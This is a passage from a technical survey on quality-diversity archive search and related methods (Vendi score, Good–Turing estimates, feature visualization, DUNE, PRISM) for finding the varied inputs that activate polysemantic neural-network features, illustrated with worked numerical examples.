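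*Vector Quantized-Elites* (Tsakonas and Chatzilygeroudis, 2025) learns the cells as well. Its network has a codebook, a fixed number of reference points whose positions are adjusted during training, and each solution is assigned to the cell of its nearest point. For a robot exploring an L-shaped room, this method covered far more of the space than MAP-Elites with a hand-made grid, in which some cells were unreachable. In a room without obstacles, where every cell was reachable, the hand-made grid produced the higher QD-score.

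Moving the cells can put elites from different cells into the same one. VQ-Elites reassigns every stored solution after each update and keeps only the better of any two that now share a cell.

Learned descriptors are also somewhat circular. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2024) observe in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback* that these descriptors capture the variation among current solutions, which may not be the variety the search needs. If a search has found only tide tables, the learned axes will describe ports, months and layouts, and the first bread recipe could fall anywhere on those axes.

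*AutoQD* (Hedayatian and Nikolaidis, 2025) describes a robot's controller by the situations it reaches and the actions it takes there. It then uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the directions of greatest variation, giving better controllers more weight. AutoQD achieved the highest QD-score on all six tasks, even though the researchers measured it on hand-designed grids that one rival had searched directly. There were only three runs per task. On one walking task, AutoQD seemed to overemphasise the feet and missed gaits that lift the whole leg. For a polysemantic feature, weighting texts by activation would shift the axes towards differences within the top mode.

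Ding and colleagues bring in human judgement. They show a person three solutions and ask whether the second or the third is more like the first. If the answer is the second, training minimises

max(0, m + D(z₁, z₂) − D(z₁, z₃)),

where the z's are the three descriptors, D is the distance between two of them and m is a margin. The loss reaches zero once the third solution is farther from the first than the second is, by at least m. An AI system can answer the questions instead of a person. This approach suits polysemantic features, since a judgement of similarity bears directly on which kinds of input count as unrelated. It fails when the judges overlook a difference that matters to the network.

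The user can also set a goal for the finished archive and evolve descriptors that meet it, as in *Quality-Diversity Meta-Evolution* (Bossens and Tarapore, 2021). The resulting archives helped robots adapt to unexpected changes faster than archives built with AURORA or CVT-MAP-Elites did. For a feature, the goal could be to predict its activation on unseen texts from the most similar elites. Bossens and Tarapore reduce the computation needed to test many descriptors by keeping a database of earlier candidates and building each new archive largely from solutions they have already scored.

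### The tested model's own activations

One can count inputs as different when the tested model represents them differently, rather than when they look different to people. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. Its method, Q-DEG, varies object positions, lighting and camera angle to find scenes in which the robot often fails. Each scene's descriptor is the model's activations just before the layer that produces actions, recorded at the start of each attempt and averaged over four attempts. PCA reduces these activations to two numbers, which place the scene in a 100 × 100 grid.

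The equivalent for a language-model feature would be the activations h(x) of some layer, which anyone studying a feature can already access. These activations cannot separate texts that the layer represents alike, and reducing them to two numbers hides further differences. Zhao and colleagues also fitted their PCA to only 32 sample scenes per task, so it could miss kinds of variation absent from those scenes.

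There is a trap if the feature is a direction v in the same layer. Its own activation could dominate one of the axes, and the cells would then sort texts into strong and weak instead of into kinds. Removing that component first avoids the problem:

h′(x) = h(x) − [(h(x) · v) / ‖v‖²] v

### Coverage and QD-score

Let a(c) be the highest activation found in cell c, and let N be the number of cells. At a threshold t,

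coverage(t) = (number of cells with a(c) ≥ t) / N

QD-score = Σ a(c), summed over the filled cells.

Papers on quality-diversity search usually count any filled cell as covered. The threshold t serves the same purpose as the minimum activation in the worked example, which excluded football texts that don't activate the feature.

The QD-score combines improvements to modes already found with discoveries of new ones. Raising the tide table's score from 10.2 to 14 adds 3.8 to the sum, while discovering the printer mode adds only 3.4. Scores also have to be non-negative, or filling a cell could lower the total. This matters when a search scores inputs by a latent's value before the ReLU, which can be negative.

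Both measures also depend on the number of evaluations. Guo and colleagues report a coverage of 0.41 on programming problems, compared with 0.28 for the language-model judge method. Their archive had 1,024 cells and each run had 500 evaluations, so no method could have filled much more than half of the cells. The comparison between methods still holds, but the 59% of cells left empty doesn't show that those kinds of program are hard to write.

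Comparing descriptors is harder because each one defines its own cells. Tsakonas and Chatzilygeroudis place every method's results on one hand-made grid for evaluation. This makes the numbers comparable but favours whatever variety the grid's designer had in mind.

Vassiliades and colleagues rejected both measures for their experiments. Both depend on the grid, and neither shows whether an archive contains the right variety. The researchers instead tested the archives on new problems. They evolved controllers in an open maze, then blocked its openings in 16 ways, each of which left a single route to the goal, and checked whether the archive held a controller that could follow that route. A similar test for a feature would be to set aside some known activating texts before the search and check afterwards whether the archive contains texts of the same kinds. This test works best on a feature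 with known modes, such as the maximum of three unrelated latents suggested in the previous section.

### Measures without a grid

The *Vendi score* estimates how many effectively different items a collection contains. It starts from a table K of similarities between every pair of items, where 1 means identical and 0 means completely different. The eigenvalues of K, rescaled to sum to 1, are λ₁, …, λₙ, and

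Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ).

The Vendi score is n for n completely different texts and 1 for n identical texts. Three copies of a tide table and one unrelated recipe give eigenvalues of 3/4 and 1/4 (the rest are zero) and a score of about 1.75. With 99 copies and one recipe, the score falls to 1.06. A rare mode therefore barely raises the score of a raw list of hits, so it is better to compute the score on the elites, where repetition has less influence.

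*AutoQD* (Hedayatian and Nikolaidis) also multiplies the Vendi score by the items' average quality. If all the items are completely different, the product equals the sum of their quality scores, as the QD-score does. Adding a low-quality near-copy lowers the product, because the average quality falls and the Vendi score hardly rises.

The *Soft QD score* from *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization* keeps the descriptor but drops the cells. Each solution acts like a lamp whose brightness is its score and whose light fades with distance. The value at a point b in descriptor space is that of the brightest light reaching it:

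v(b) = maxₙ fₙ · exp(−‖b − bₙ‖² / 2σ²)

Here fₙ is the score of solution n, bₙ is its position, and σ controls how far each solution's contribution spreads around its position. The Soft QD score is the integral of v(b) over the whole space. Adding a solution never lowers this score, and for very small σ it approaches the ordinary QD-score on a fine grid, up to a constant factor.

Inputs can still collide, but only partially. A tide table scoring 10.2 contributes more than printer instructions scoring 3.4, even at the instructions' own position, unless the two are at least 1.48σ apart (the distance d at which 10.2 · exp(−d²/2σ²) = 3.4). In one dimension, at a distance of σ, the instructions add only about 11% of what they would add alone. σ therefore has the same effect as cell size, and someone still has to choose it. The Vendi score likewise depends on the chosen measure of similarity.

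Hedayatian and Nikolaidis also derive a search method from the Soft QD score. It uses gradients to raise each solution's quality and push similar solutions apart, so it doesn't work directly on discrete tokens.

Another gridless measure, the covering radius, comes up later with process reward models.

### Most cells should stay empty

Although a full grid is a good result for a walking robot, it would be suspicious for a feature, because it would mean that the feature doesn't distinguish between topics or forms, or that the threshold is too low. The invented feature should not activate on most football texts, so a researcher who aimed for 100% coverage would be rewarding the search for finding rare exceptions.

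The natural denominator is the number of cells in which some input reaches the threshold, but the search is meant to discover that number. The number of filled cells gives a minimum. As in any archive, a cell may be empty because no text can belong to it or because the search missed it, but here it may also be empty because its texts never activate the feature.

Recording how many texts the search tried in each cell helps separate these cases. If a fixed generator independently writes 300 football texts and none reaches the threshold, one can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its football texts would. An empty cell with no attempts doesn't support this conclusion. The 1% limit applies only to that generator, so an optimiser may still find a football text that reaches the threshold but that the generator would almost never write.

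Software testers face the same problem. A *fuzzer* is a program that feeds another program huge numbers of generated inputs to find faults. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) imagines a researcher whose fuzzer has run for a week and reached 60% of a program's branches, the alternative paths its code can take. Some or all of the remaining branches may be impossible to reach with any input, so the fuzzer might already have covered every branch it can.

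### Estimating what remains unseen

Böhme's answer comes from ecology. Biologists who sample insects in a rain forest never catch every species, so they estimate how many they missed from how often they caught each of the species they found. If many species turned up only once, there are probably more that they missed. Böhme treats each test input as a caught animal and each kind of program behaviour as a species. For a feature, an animal would be a *hit* (a text that reaches the threshold), and a species would be a group of similar hits.

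Suppose a researcher draws texts at random from a fixed source until 200 of them are hits, and sorts these into 20 groups. Eight groups have one member each and four have two. The *Good–Turing estimate* of the chance that the next hit belongs to a new group is the number of groups seen once divided by the number of hits:

8 / 200 = 4%

If any one of the 200 hits had arrived last, it would have been the first of its group only if that group had no other members. This is true of 8 of the 200.

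To estimate the total number of groups, ecologists often use *Chao1*. If S groups have turned up, f₁ of them once and f₂ of them twice, the estimate is

S + f₁² / (2f₂) = 20 + 64 / 8 = 28.

About eight groups are still missing. They make up 29% of all groups but only about 4% of hits, or roughly 0.5% each. Chao1 is best read as a minimum, since a sample gives almost no information about groups that would hardly ever appear in it.

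Both estimates apply only to the source. If the source is a collection of English web pages, the eight missing groups do not include a mode that appears only in Finnish poetry. The estimates also depend on how finely the researcher divides the hits, because splitting the groups further creates more groups that occur only once.

*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) applies the Good–Turing estimate to long tests that have found no errors. The estimate still gives an upper bound on the chance that the next input reveals an error, because such an input would also show a new kind of behaviour. Similarly, if a researcher worries that a probe responds to a particular harmless topic but has not yet seen that topic among the hits, the estimate gives a rough limit on how often it would appear among hits from the same source.

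### Why guided search breaks these estimates

Good–Turing and Chao1 assume that draws are independent and come from the same distribution. MAP-Elites violates both assumptions because it creates new texts by altering ones it has already found.

Suppose the search continues from the 200 hits above. It uses the elite of each of the eight single-member groups as a parent, and each parent produces one more text in the same group, so no group now has only one member. Good–Turing gives 0%, and Chao1 gives 20 groups in total. Both estimates now imply that the search is complete, although the new texts provide no information about the missing groups.

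The bias can also go in the opposite direction, because a search that has just reached a new region may discover groups faster than we would expect from its earlier hits. The counts have to come from a log of all hits, because the archive keeps only one text per cell and would make every group confined to one cell appear to have been seen once.

Böhme tested the estimates with AFL, a widely used fuzzer that is guided by earlier results. In runs on six programs that totalled 8.2 months of computing, the bias was reasonably low and shrank as the number of inputs grew. But fuzzers can run programs very quickly, whereas testing each candidate for a feature requires running a language model. An archive search would have far fewer hits, so the bias would have less opportunity to shrink.

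Ecologists' standard correction for unequal sampling is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which weights each observation by one divided by its probability of being sampled. If a search makes bread recipes ten times as likely as the original source does, each recipe counts for a tenth as much. These probabilities are hard to know in MAP-Elites, because a text's chance of appearing depends on a long chain of ancestors and random alterations. Weighting also can't account for a group that the search had no chance of reaching.

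Böhme sketched ways to correct the bias in guided fuzzers and left their development to later work. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz returned to the subject in "Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing" (2021). Greybox fuzzers use feedback from the tested program to choose their next inputs, much as an archive search uses activations. Applying such a correction to text would still require a model of how a language model's rewrites move between groups.

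A simpler solution is to run two searches. One draws texts from a generator that stays fixed regardless of the results, and the researcher calculates Good–Turing and Chao1 from its hits alone. The other is the archive search, which can adapt. If the archive then contains 15 groups that the fixed generator never produced, when Chao1 had predicted about eight such groups, either the estimate was too low or the archive has reached kinds of text that the generator doesn't produce. Drawing more texts from the generator can help distinguish these explanations, since any groups it can produce should eventually start to appear.

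## Image networks: archives of test images and a picture for each facet of a neuron

Researchers have run archive searches on image networks since at least 2014, mainly to collect images that a network misjudges. Others, without using an archive, have generated a separate picture for each kind of image that activates a given neuron.

### An evolved image for every class

*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) used MAP-Elites to evolve images for AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier. AlexNet learned from ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs, which fall into 1,000 classes such as "starfish" and "baseball". For each image, it outputs one confidence per class, and the confidences add up to 1.

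The archive had one cell per class, and each cell's elite was the image with the highest confidence for that class. An altered copy of an image replaced the elite in every cell where it scored higher, so one image could hold several cells. Unlike in standard MAP-Elites, each cell had its own score, and the search needed no descriptor.

Nguyen and colleagues compared two ways of encoding an image. The first stored three numbers for each of 256 × 256 pixels, and the second stored a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its coordinates. One change to a CPPN affects many pixels, so its images tend to contain symmetry and repetition.

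With the pixel encoding, the median confidence across classes was 21.6% after 20,000 generations, although 45 classes reached at least 99%. With CPPNs, the median was 88.1% after 5,000 generations, about the same as for natural photographs. Someone who saw only the pixel archive might conclude that artificial images rarely activate these neurons strongly. A low score in an archive cell can therefore result from the encoding.

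Most of the evolved images were unrecognisable to people. The "starfish" image had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" image had red stitching on white. An image needs to contain only what distinguishes its class from the other 999, so the strongest input in a cell may look nothing like the images the network is ordinarily used on.

Each cell in this archive corresponds to one of the network's classes, and each class has its own output neuron, so the archive holds one strong image for each of 1,000 features. Mapping a polysemantic feature instead requires many cells for a single feature. Separate runs did produce different patterns for the same class, which Nguyen and colleagues took as a sign that each class neuron responds to several patterns. But repeating a search is an unreliable way to find them all, because nothing keeps a new run from finding the same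 patterns again.

Dog and cat classes scored poorly. One possible reason is that the confidences add up to 1, so an image evolved for "Japanese spaniel" must also not look like a Blenheim spaniel. For mapping one class neuron, its value before the network turns the outputs into confidences would be a better score, because using confidence also rewards images for not activating other neurons.

The archive was also partly specific to the network. A second network with the same design and training data, but different random starting weights, put about 64% of the images in the same class as the first. The figure was only about 20% between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different designs.

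In 2015 Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune used the name "Innovation Engine" for this combination of a diversity-seeking search and a network that scores the results. *Creative Generation of 3D Objects with Deep Learning and Innovation Engines*, by Lehman, Risi and Clune, extended it from images to solid objects. Their program rendered each object from six angles and multiplied the network's six confidences for a class, so an object scored well only if it resembled the class from all six angles.

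Dog breeds were again hard to evolve, so Lehman and colleagues added broader cells. The score for "dog", for example, was the sum of the confidences for all breeds. An object that looked like a dog but like no particular breed could then survive and become a parent. Broader cells would not help an archive for a single feature, because every cell there uses the same activation as its score. The elite of a broad "bread" cell would be the best elite from the narrower bread cells.

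### DeepHyperion: a map of a network's mistakes

*DeepHyperion* (Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues, 2021) used MAP-Elites to find varied inputs that make a network fail. It tested a handwritten-digit classifier and a simulated self-driving car that steers using camera images. Unlike the evolved ImageNet images, these inputs were sorted into cells by measured properties.

To choose the properties for digits, three of the researchers examined 30 images and agreed on boldness, smoothness, discontinuity and rotation. They then rated another 600 images and looked for formulas that matched their ratings. The number of light pixels correlated at 0.67 with boldness, and the total length of the gaps between strokes correlated at 0.90 with discontinuity. The best formula for smoothness reached only 0.05, and the researchers often disagreed in their ratings of it, so they dropped that property. Checking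 formulas against human ratings would also suit an archive of texts.

For a digit image x, the misbehaviour score is

m(x) = (confidence in the correct digit) − (highest confidence in any other digit).

An image of a 5 that the classifier gives a confidence of 0.70 for "5" and 0.20 for "6" scores the difference, 0.50. If the confidences are 0.40 and 0.55, the score is −0.15 and the classifier is wrong. The search looks for the lowest score in each cell. For the car, the score is half the lane's width minus the car's distance from the centre of the lane, so it is negative once the car has left the lane.

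The negative of m(x) behaves like a feature's activation. Apart from exact ties, its activation set at a threshold of 0 is the set of misclassified images. DeepHyperion is therefore close to the search a polysemantic feature needs, with one score and many kinds of input.

DeepHyperion stores each digit as a set of curves and alters it by moving their control points, so the result still looks like handwriting. The reported runs all started from images of fives. After an hour of searching, every pair of axes had more than 100 cells containing misclassified images. Some were thin fives that leaned to the left, and others were bold fives whose stroke closed into a loop, as in a 6 or a 9. These look like separate kinds of error, but a person might also read some of the looped fives as sixes, and in those cases the alteration has changed the correct label.

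The driving maps had up to 25 × 25 cells. With the most productive pair of axes, the search filled an average of 111.8 cells in ten hours, about 18% of a full 625-cell grid, and an average of 53.4 of those cells contained a failure. The rest of the grid may not be reachable, because its edges came from the most extreme values that any tested tool produced on each axis separately, and some combinations of values may be impossible.

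Those two axes were the car's average position in its lane and how much its steering varied. Both describe the car's behaviour, and the resulting map had a clear region where failures were likely. A map based on two properties of the road, the number of turns and the sharpest curve, had no such region. Zohdinasab and colleagues suggest that behavioural properties may characterise failures better. But a car that drives close to the edge of its lane on average is already close to failing, so the position axis partly measures the same thing as the score.

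The researchers also compared DeepHyperion with two other test generators, giving each the same time. DLFuzz alters pixels directly. DeepJanus searches for pairs of similar inputs where only one causes a failure, and it also rewards diversity. On digits, DeepHyperion found 1,163 to 7,292 failures on average, depending on the axes, compared with 43 for DeepJanus and 111 for DLFuzz. On driving, DeepHyperion found 140 to 213, compared with about 5 for DeepJanus.

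DeepHyperion also found failures in more cells than its rivals, but the comparison used axes that only DeepHyperion had been searching. The total failure counts avoid that problem but include near-copies, because a failing input often still fails after a small change.

For each cell, DeepHyperion also reports the share of all generated inputs, including discarded ones, that failed. It highlights a cell if the share exceeds 80% and the lower end of its confidence interval exceeds 65%. This distinguishes a cell with one rare failure from a cell where nearly everything fails. The share covers only inputs from the search, many of which descend from earlier failures, so it is not the error rate for ordinary handwriting.

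### One picture for each facet

Properties such as boldness are much harder to choose for a hidden neuron, because nobody knows in advance which differences matter to it. The usual approach is to generate a picture that activates the neuron strongly, a technique that Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, call activation maximisation. The program starts from some image and repeatedly adjusts its pixels to increase

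f(x) − R(x),

where f(x) is the neuron's activation and R(x) is a penalty for looking unnatural. This gives one picture per run, and early experiments usually reached the same picture from different random starting images.

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, chose the starting images more carefully. One of their examples is the output neuron for "grocery store" in a network much like AlexNet:

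1. Collect the roughly 1,300 training photographs labelled "grocery store".
2. Run each photograph through the network and record the 4,096 activations of a late layer.
3. Compress these to 50 numbers with PCA, and then to two with t-SNE, a method that places similar items near one another on a flat map.
4. Divide the map into ten clusters.
5. Average the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each cluster, pixel by pixel.
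6. Start a separate optimisation from each of the ten blurry averages.

The resulting pictures show rows of differently coloured produce, a scene with a cashier, and the front of a store from the car park. The researchers call these *facets*. Earlier methods often mixed fragments of several facets in one picture. A picture of the produce facet can also resemble another class. The network ranked "custard apple" first for one such picture and "fig" first for another, with "grocery store" second for both.

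A hidden neuron has no class label, so the researchers used the 1,000 images out of 50,000 that activated it most. If a weaker mode has no images in that top 2%, it gets no cluster and no picture. Collecting images by label leaves out those from other classes that activate the neuron. Neither collection would contain the unrecognisable patterns that MAP-Elites evolved for AlexNet.

Optimisation that starts in a cluster may not stay there. For one hidden neuron, one starting image looked like a white photocopier and another like a truck, but both turned into a yellow dog. Stuffed or cut-open peppers turned into whole ones. The optimisation may reach whole peppers from a wider range of starting images, or the neuron may not respond to stuffing at all.

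An archive would expose the first problem by putting both yellow dogs in the same cell. Nguyen and colleagues' method has no such check and always returns as many pictures as the user asks for, so getting ten pictures does not mean the neuron has ten facets. They describe finding the true number of facets as an open question.

Another hidden neuron's picture seemed to combine a turtle with a scuba diver. The 15 images that activated the neuron most included turtles, divers, whales and sharks. The clusters may have been too coarse to separate the animals from the divers, or the neuron may respond to underwater scenes in general. Two further visualisation methods did not show which explanation was right. Photographs of turtles and divers on dry land might help decide, because a neuron for underwater scenes should respond to them much less.

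### Pushing pictures apart

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, proposed a simpler way to get several pictures, which does not need a collection of photographs to start from. They optimise the pictures together and add a *diversity term* to the objective. For n pictures, a basic version would maximise

Σᵢ f(xᵢ) − λ Σᵢ₍<ⱼ₎ s(xᵢ, xⱼ),

where the second sum runs over all pairs, s measures how similar two pictures are, and λ sets how much similarity costs. Olah and colleagues report that in the lower layers this can reveal different facets of a feature. It can also find kinds of image that are missing from the dataset, which clustering photographs is less likely to do.

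But whether weaker modes appear depends on λ. Suppose a neuron has one mode that peaks at 10 and another, completely different one that peaks at 6. Two pictures from the strong mode, with activations of 10 and 9.5 and a similarity of 0.8, give a total of 19.5 − 0.8λ. One picture from each mode gives 16. The second pair scores higher only if λ is above about 4.4, and a still weaker mode would need a larger λ. If λ is very large, the pictures become more different but activate the neuron less. An archive avoids this trade-off as long as the two modes fall in different cells.

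Even with a good λ, the optimisation may not reach the weaker mode, because gradient steps may have to pass through images that barely activate the neuron. If the neuron has only one broad mode, the diversity term spreads the pictures across it, so different pictures do not always come from different modes.

### Invariance is not polysemanticity

A broad mode can be interesting in itself. In *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018) also searched for batches of images that strongly activate a unit and differ as much as possible from each other. They wanted to find the unit's *invariances*, the changes to an image that don't affect the unit's response. In the early layers of the image network VGG-19, some units were almost perfectly invariant to phase, and others tolerated small, smooth distortions.

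Phase describes where the light and dark bars fall in a striped pattern. If the brightness at position u is sin(2πu/w + φ), then w is the width of one full cycle and φ is the phase. Changing φ slides the stripes sideways. A unit can respond equally to every phase by summing the squares of two filter responses, A cos φ and A sin φ, because that sum is A² for every φ.

Suppose an archive for such a unit divides φ into eight intervals. The search would fill all eight cells with equally strong images, and the QD-score would be eight times that of a single image, even though the unit has only one mode, a continuous family of similar inputs. A polysemantic unit instead responds to separate, unrelated groups of images, and the images between those groups do not activate it.

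One way to distinguish the two cases is to look for a chain of small changes from one elite to another along which the activation never drops below the threshold. Sliding the stripes is such a chain. A researcher who tried only blends of two images could wrongly conclude that the unit has two modes. Stripes at φ = 0 and φ = π have light and dark exactly reversed, so an equal blend is plain grey and does not activate the unit.

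The chain also has to stay among realistic images. The evolved ImageNet images show that images very unlike photographs can produce strong activation, so a chain of meaningless patterns might connect two unrelated groups. For text, each step would be a fluent rewrite, and researchers would have to judge how large a step to allow.

Separate groups can also be related. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen and colleagues blended pairs of photographs from different clusters in several proportions and started an optimisation from each blend. The results usually showed one facet or the other and seldom a mixture, which suggests separate peaks. But one facet was close-ups of ostrich heads and another was ostriches seen from afar. A neuron with several groups is therefore polysemantic only if their contents are unrelated, and this can't be determined from activations alone.

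Neuroscientists cannot compute how a living neuron will respond to a new image. Cadena and colleagues also applied their method to a network trained to predict responses in the primate visual cortex. For mice, Zhiwei Ding, Dat Tran and colleagues went further and tested the images on real neurons in their 2023 paper *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex*.

In one study, researchers recorded neurons while mice viewed natural scenes, and trained a network to predict the responses. They used this model to generate *diverse exciting inputs*, sets of substantially different images that should each drive the same neuron strongly. They then showed the images to mice and confirmed that the real neurons responded. This test was needed because the images could have scored highly only through errors in the model. The neurons combined invariance with a fixed preference. In one part of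 its receptive field, a neuron responded to a texture at any phase, while in the other part it required a particular pattern.

### Separating concepts by their causes

The methods above group images by how they look or by how a layer represents them. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) groups them by what makes the neuron activate. If dogs and violins both activate a neuron, they probably do so through different units in the previous layer. DUNE uses this difference to divide the neuron into several subunits, ideally one for each concept.

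Before any nonlinearity, a neuron's value is a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations plus a constant. DUNE collects the image regions that activate the neuron most strongly. For each region, it computes a vector of the contributions from the previous layer's units, where a unit's contribution is its activation times its weight. It scales these vectors to equal length, clusters them, and divides the neuron's incoming weights among the clusters. Each weight goes to the cluster or clusters where its unit clearly matters most, or is shared equally among all clusters if none stands out.

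Here is an invented neuron with three inputs:

| | Fur unit | String unit | Brown unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original weight | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Dog subunit | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Violin subunit | 0 | 3 | 0.5 |

Suppose a photograph of a dog gives the three inputs activations of 4, 0 and 2. The original neuron's value is 10, the dog subunit's is 9 and the violin subunit's is 1. The subunits' values always add up to the original neuron's value because their weights add up to its weights. The rest of the network therefore behaves exactly as before, whereas an SAE's reconstruction introduces errors.

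Bağcı and colleagues tested DUNE mainly on DINOv2, a vision network from Meta. They measured how similar the 100 images that most activate a unit are to one another, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 36.2 for the original neurons, 56.9 for the best SAE and 64.9 for DUNE's subunits. Dividing the weights at random gave much worse results, so the improvement does not come only from having more units.

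They also tested how well a single concept could predict a unit's activation across all test images, including those that activate it weakly. The average correlation rose from 0.10 for the original neurons to 0.34 for the subunits, the highest value in the comparison and slightly above the best SAE. A correlation of 0.34 still leaves most of the variation in a subunit's activation unexplained.

DUNE also supports causal tests. In an image-captioning model, the researchers switched off the subunits that contributed most to the model's answer that a target object, such as a cake, was present. They then multiplied the share of captions that no longer mentioned the target by the share of other objects that the captions still mentioned. The best setting scored 0.39, equivalent, for instance, to removing 62% of the targets and keeping 62% of the other objects. This score was higher than those of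 SAEs or the original neurons, but far from a clean removal.

Like the other methods that start from strong examples, DUNE can miss weak modes. For the DINOv2 examples, it used each neuron's top 400,000 regions out of roughly 2.6 million. This is far broader than a list of twenty images, but a rare or weak concept could still be absent or contribute too few regions to form a cluster. DUNE also cannot separate two concepts that the previous layer has already mixed, because the same earlier units would be responsible for both.

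Its clustering method, HDBSCAN, finds dense groups without a preset number of clusters. In one experiment it split 673 of the layer's 768 neurons, but that number depends on the clustering settings, so it is not a count of polysemantic neurons. Invariance could also affect the number. If each earlier unit prefers a different phase, the contributions change gradually as the stripes slide, tracing out a ring. HDBSCAN can keep this ring as one cluster if the images cover every phase without gaps, whereas a method that must return four clusters would cut it into four.

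The list of contributions could also serve as the behaviour descriptor of an archive. Two inputs would then count as different if different parts of the previous layer activated the feature. Such a search could look for inputs that the dataset lacks, which DUNE alone does not do. Bağcı and colleagues have applied the same construction to neurons in two small language models, Gemma 3 270M and Qwen3 0.6B, so researchers could also compute this descriptor for texts.

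## PRISM: sampling and clustering the texts that activate a feature

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) clusters the texts that activate a feature, much as the image methods in the previous section clustered the photographs that activate a neuron. It labels each cluster, so one feature can have several labels. The result resembles an archive because each cluster has its strongest texts, but those texts all come from an existing corpus instead of a search.

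### From a corpus to five labels

PRISM takes three steps for each feature:

1. **Sampling.** Run the model on excerpts from web pages, each 512 tokens long, and average the feature's activation over each excerpt. Rank the excerpts by this average, divide the top 1% into 1,000 equal slices, and take one excerpt from each slice.
2. **Clustering.** Compute an embedding of each excerpt and sort the 1,000 embeddings into five clusters with k-means, the same repeated averaging that places the cells in CVT-MAP-Elites.
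3. **Labelling.** Show a language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, the 20 excerpts with the highest averages in each cluster and ask what they have in common. Brackets mark the tokens where the feature is most active.

In a corpus of 10 million excerpts, the 1,000 strongest would be the top 0.01%. PRISM would instead take about one in a hundred of the top 100,000, which gives weaker modes a better chance of being sampled.

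For the invented feature from the first section, the top 20 texts were all tide tables. Its dataset has 100,000 texts, so PRISM would take the whole top 1,000, which would include 300 to 400 bread recipes and 400 to 500 printer messages as well as all 200 tide tables.

A real example is neuron 3815 in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI language model from 2019. Earlier work had listed it as "possibly monosemantic", meaning it might respond to only one concept. PRISM's labels for it include quantities and time periods, indefinite articles, and opinions. The first two labels may be related, since "a week" contains both an article and a time period. The opinions label is harder to connect to either, so it is stronger evidence that the neuron is polysemantic.

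Two of PRISM's choices affect which modes it can separate. The first is to average a feature's activation over each excerpt. If a feature reaches 10 at one token and stays at zero elsewhere, the excerpt's average is about 0.02, so it ranks below an excerpt where the feature stays at 0.1 throughout. Averaging therefore suits neurons that are active at most tokens better than SAE latents, which are usually zero.

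The second is embedding the whole excerpt. An embedding mostly reflects what a text is about, so if a feature responds to a small grammatical detail, k-means may divide its texts by subject instead. Something like this happened with an SAE latent for Gemma 2, whose five labels all referred to time and differed only in context.

### Scoring how different the labels are

K-means always returns five clusters, even for a feature with one mode. PRISM therefore needs a way to tell five different concepts from one concept described five times. Its *polysemanticity score* is the average cosine similarity between the embeddings e₁, …, e₅ of the labels:

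S = (1/10) · Σᵢ₍<ⱼ₎ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)

There are ten pairs. A low score means that the labels differ, so lower scores indicate more polysemanticity.

The score depends on both the number of modes and how k-means divides them. Suppose two labels have a similarity of 0.9 if they describe the same mode and 0.3 if they describe different modes. A feature with three labels for tides and two for bread scores 0.54. With four for tides and one for bread, it scores 0.66 and looks less polysemantic, although it still has two modes.

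Seven people labelled the clusters of eight features and rated how varied their own labels were. Their ratings agreed well with PRISM's scores. For one GPT-2 XL neuron, for example, the human rating was 0.40 and PRISM's score was 0.38. But the participants saw the same clusters as the language model, so the study tests only the labelling and scoring, not the earlier sampling or clustering.

Labels can also differ because they are inaccurate. Kopf and colleagues gave each feature five labels taken at random from other features, and these were usually much less similar to one another than the real ones. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, however, the real labels were often almost as dissimilar as random ones. The researchers conclude that Llama's neurons probably respond to more diverse things. Llama's labels may instead be inaccurate, since the next test shows that on average they predict activation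 hardly better than chance.

A single label can also cover a mixed cluster. One label for an SAE latent in GPT-2 Small lists teriyaki chicken, a type of sedan, leggings and plumbing services, among other things. The polysemanticity score compares this label with the feature's other four but doesn't measure the variety within it.

### Scoring whether a label is right

To test a label, Gemini writes ten texts that fit it. The researchers compare the feature's average activation on these texts with its average activation on 1,000 random control texts. They use two measures:

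AUC = share of all (control, label) pairs in which the label's text has the higher activation

MAD = (mean for the label's texts − mean for the controls) / (standard deviation of the controls)

An AUC of 0.5 is chance level, and an AUC of 1 means that every text written for the label activates the feature more strongly than every control text. MAD, the mean activation difference, also depends on how far apart the two groups' activations are.

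AUC is a fairer measure than MAD for weak modes. If the controls had the same mix as the invented dataset, texts about printer errors would have an AUC of about 0.98, nearly as high as that of tide tables, because so few controls activate the feature. The MAD of the printer-error texts would be only about a third of the tide tables' MAD.

Neither measure works well for very common words. Almost every control text contains "a" or "an", so texts written for "indefinite articles" stand out only if they contain unusually many of them.

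Kopf and colleagues compared PRISM with several methods that write one label per feature, using 60 features per model, or 59 for GPT-2 Small. One of these methods, GPT-Explain, comes from OpenAI's *language models can explain neurons in language models*, which used GPT-4 to write and score explanations of neurons. The table gives the mean AUC of PRISM and of the best single-label method for each model. Gemma Scope is a collection of SAEs for Gemma 2.

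| Features | Best single-label method | PRISM, average of five labels | PRISM, best of five labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.64 (GPT-Explain) | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct neurons | 0.59 (Transluce-Explain) | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| GPT-2 Small SAE latents | 0.57 (Output-Centric) | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma Scope SAE latents | 0.62 (Neuronpedia) | 0.43 | 0.54 |

PRISM's best label is clearly better than the best rival label on neurons, about as good on GPT-2 Small's latents, and worse on Gemma Scope's. Its average label is about as good as GPT-Explain's single label on GPT-2 XL and worse than the best rival label everywhere else.

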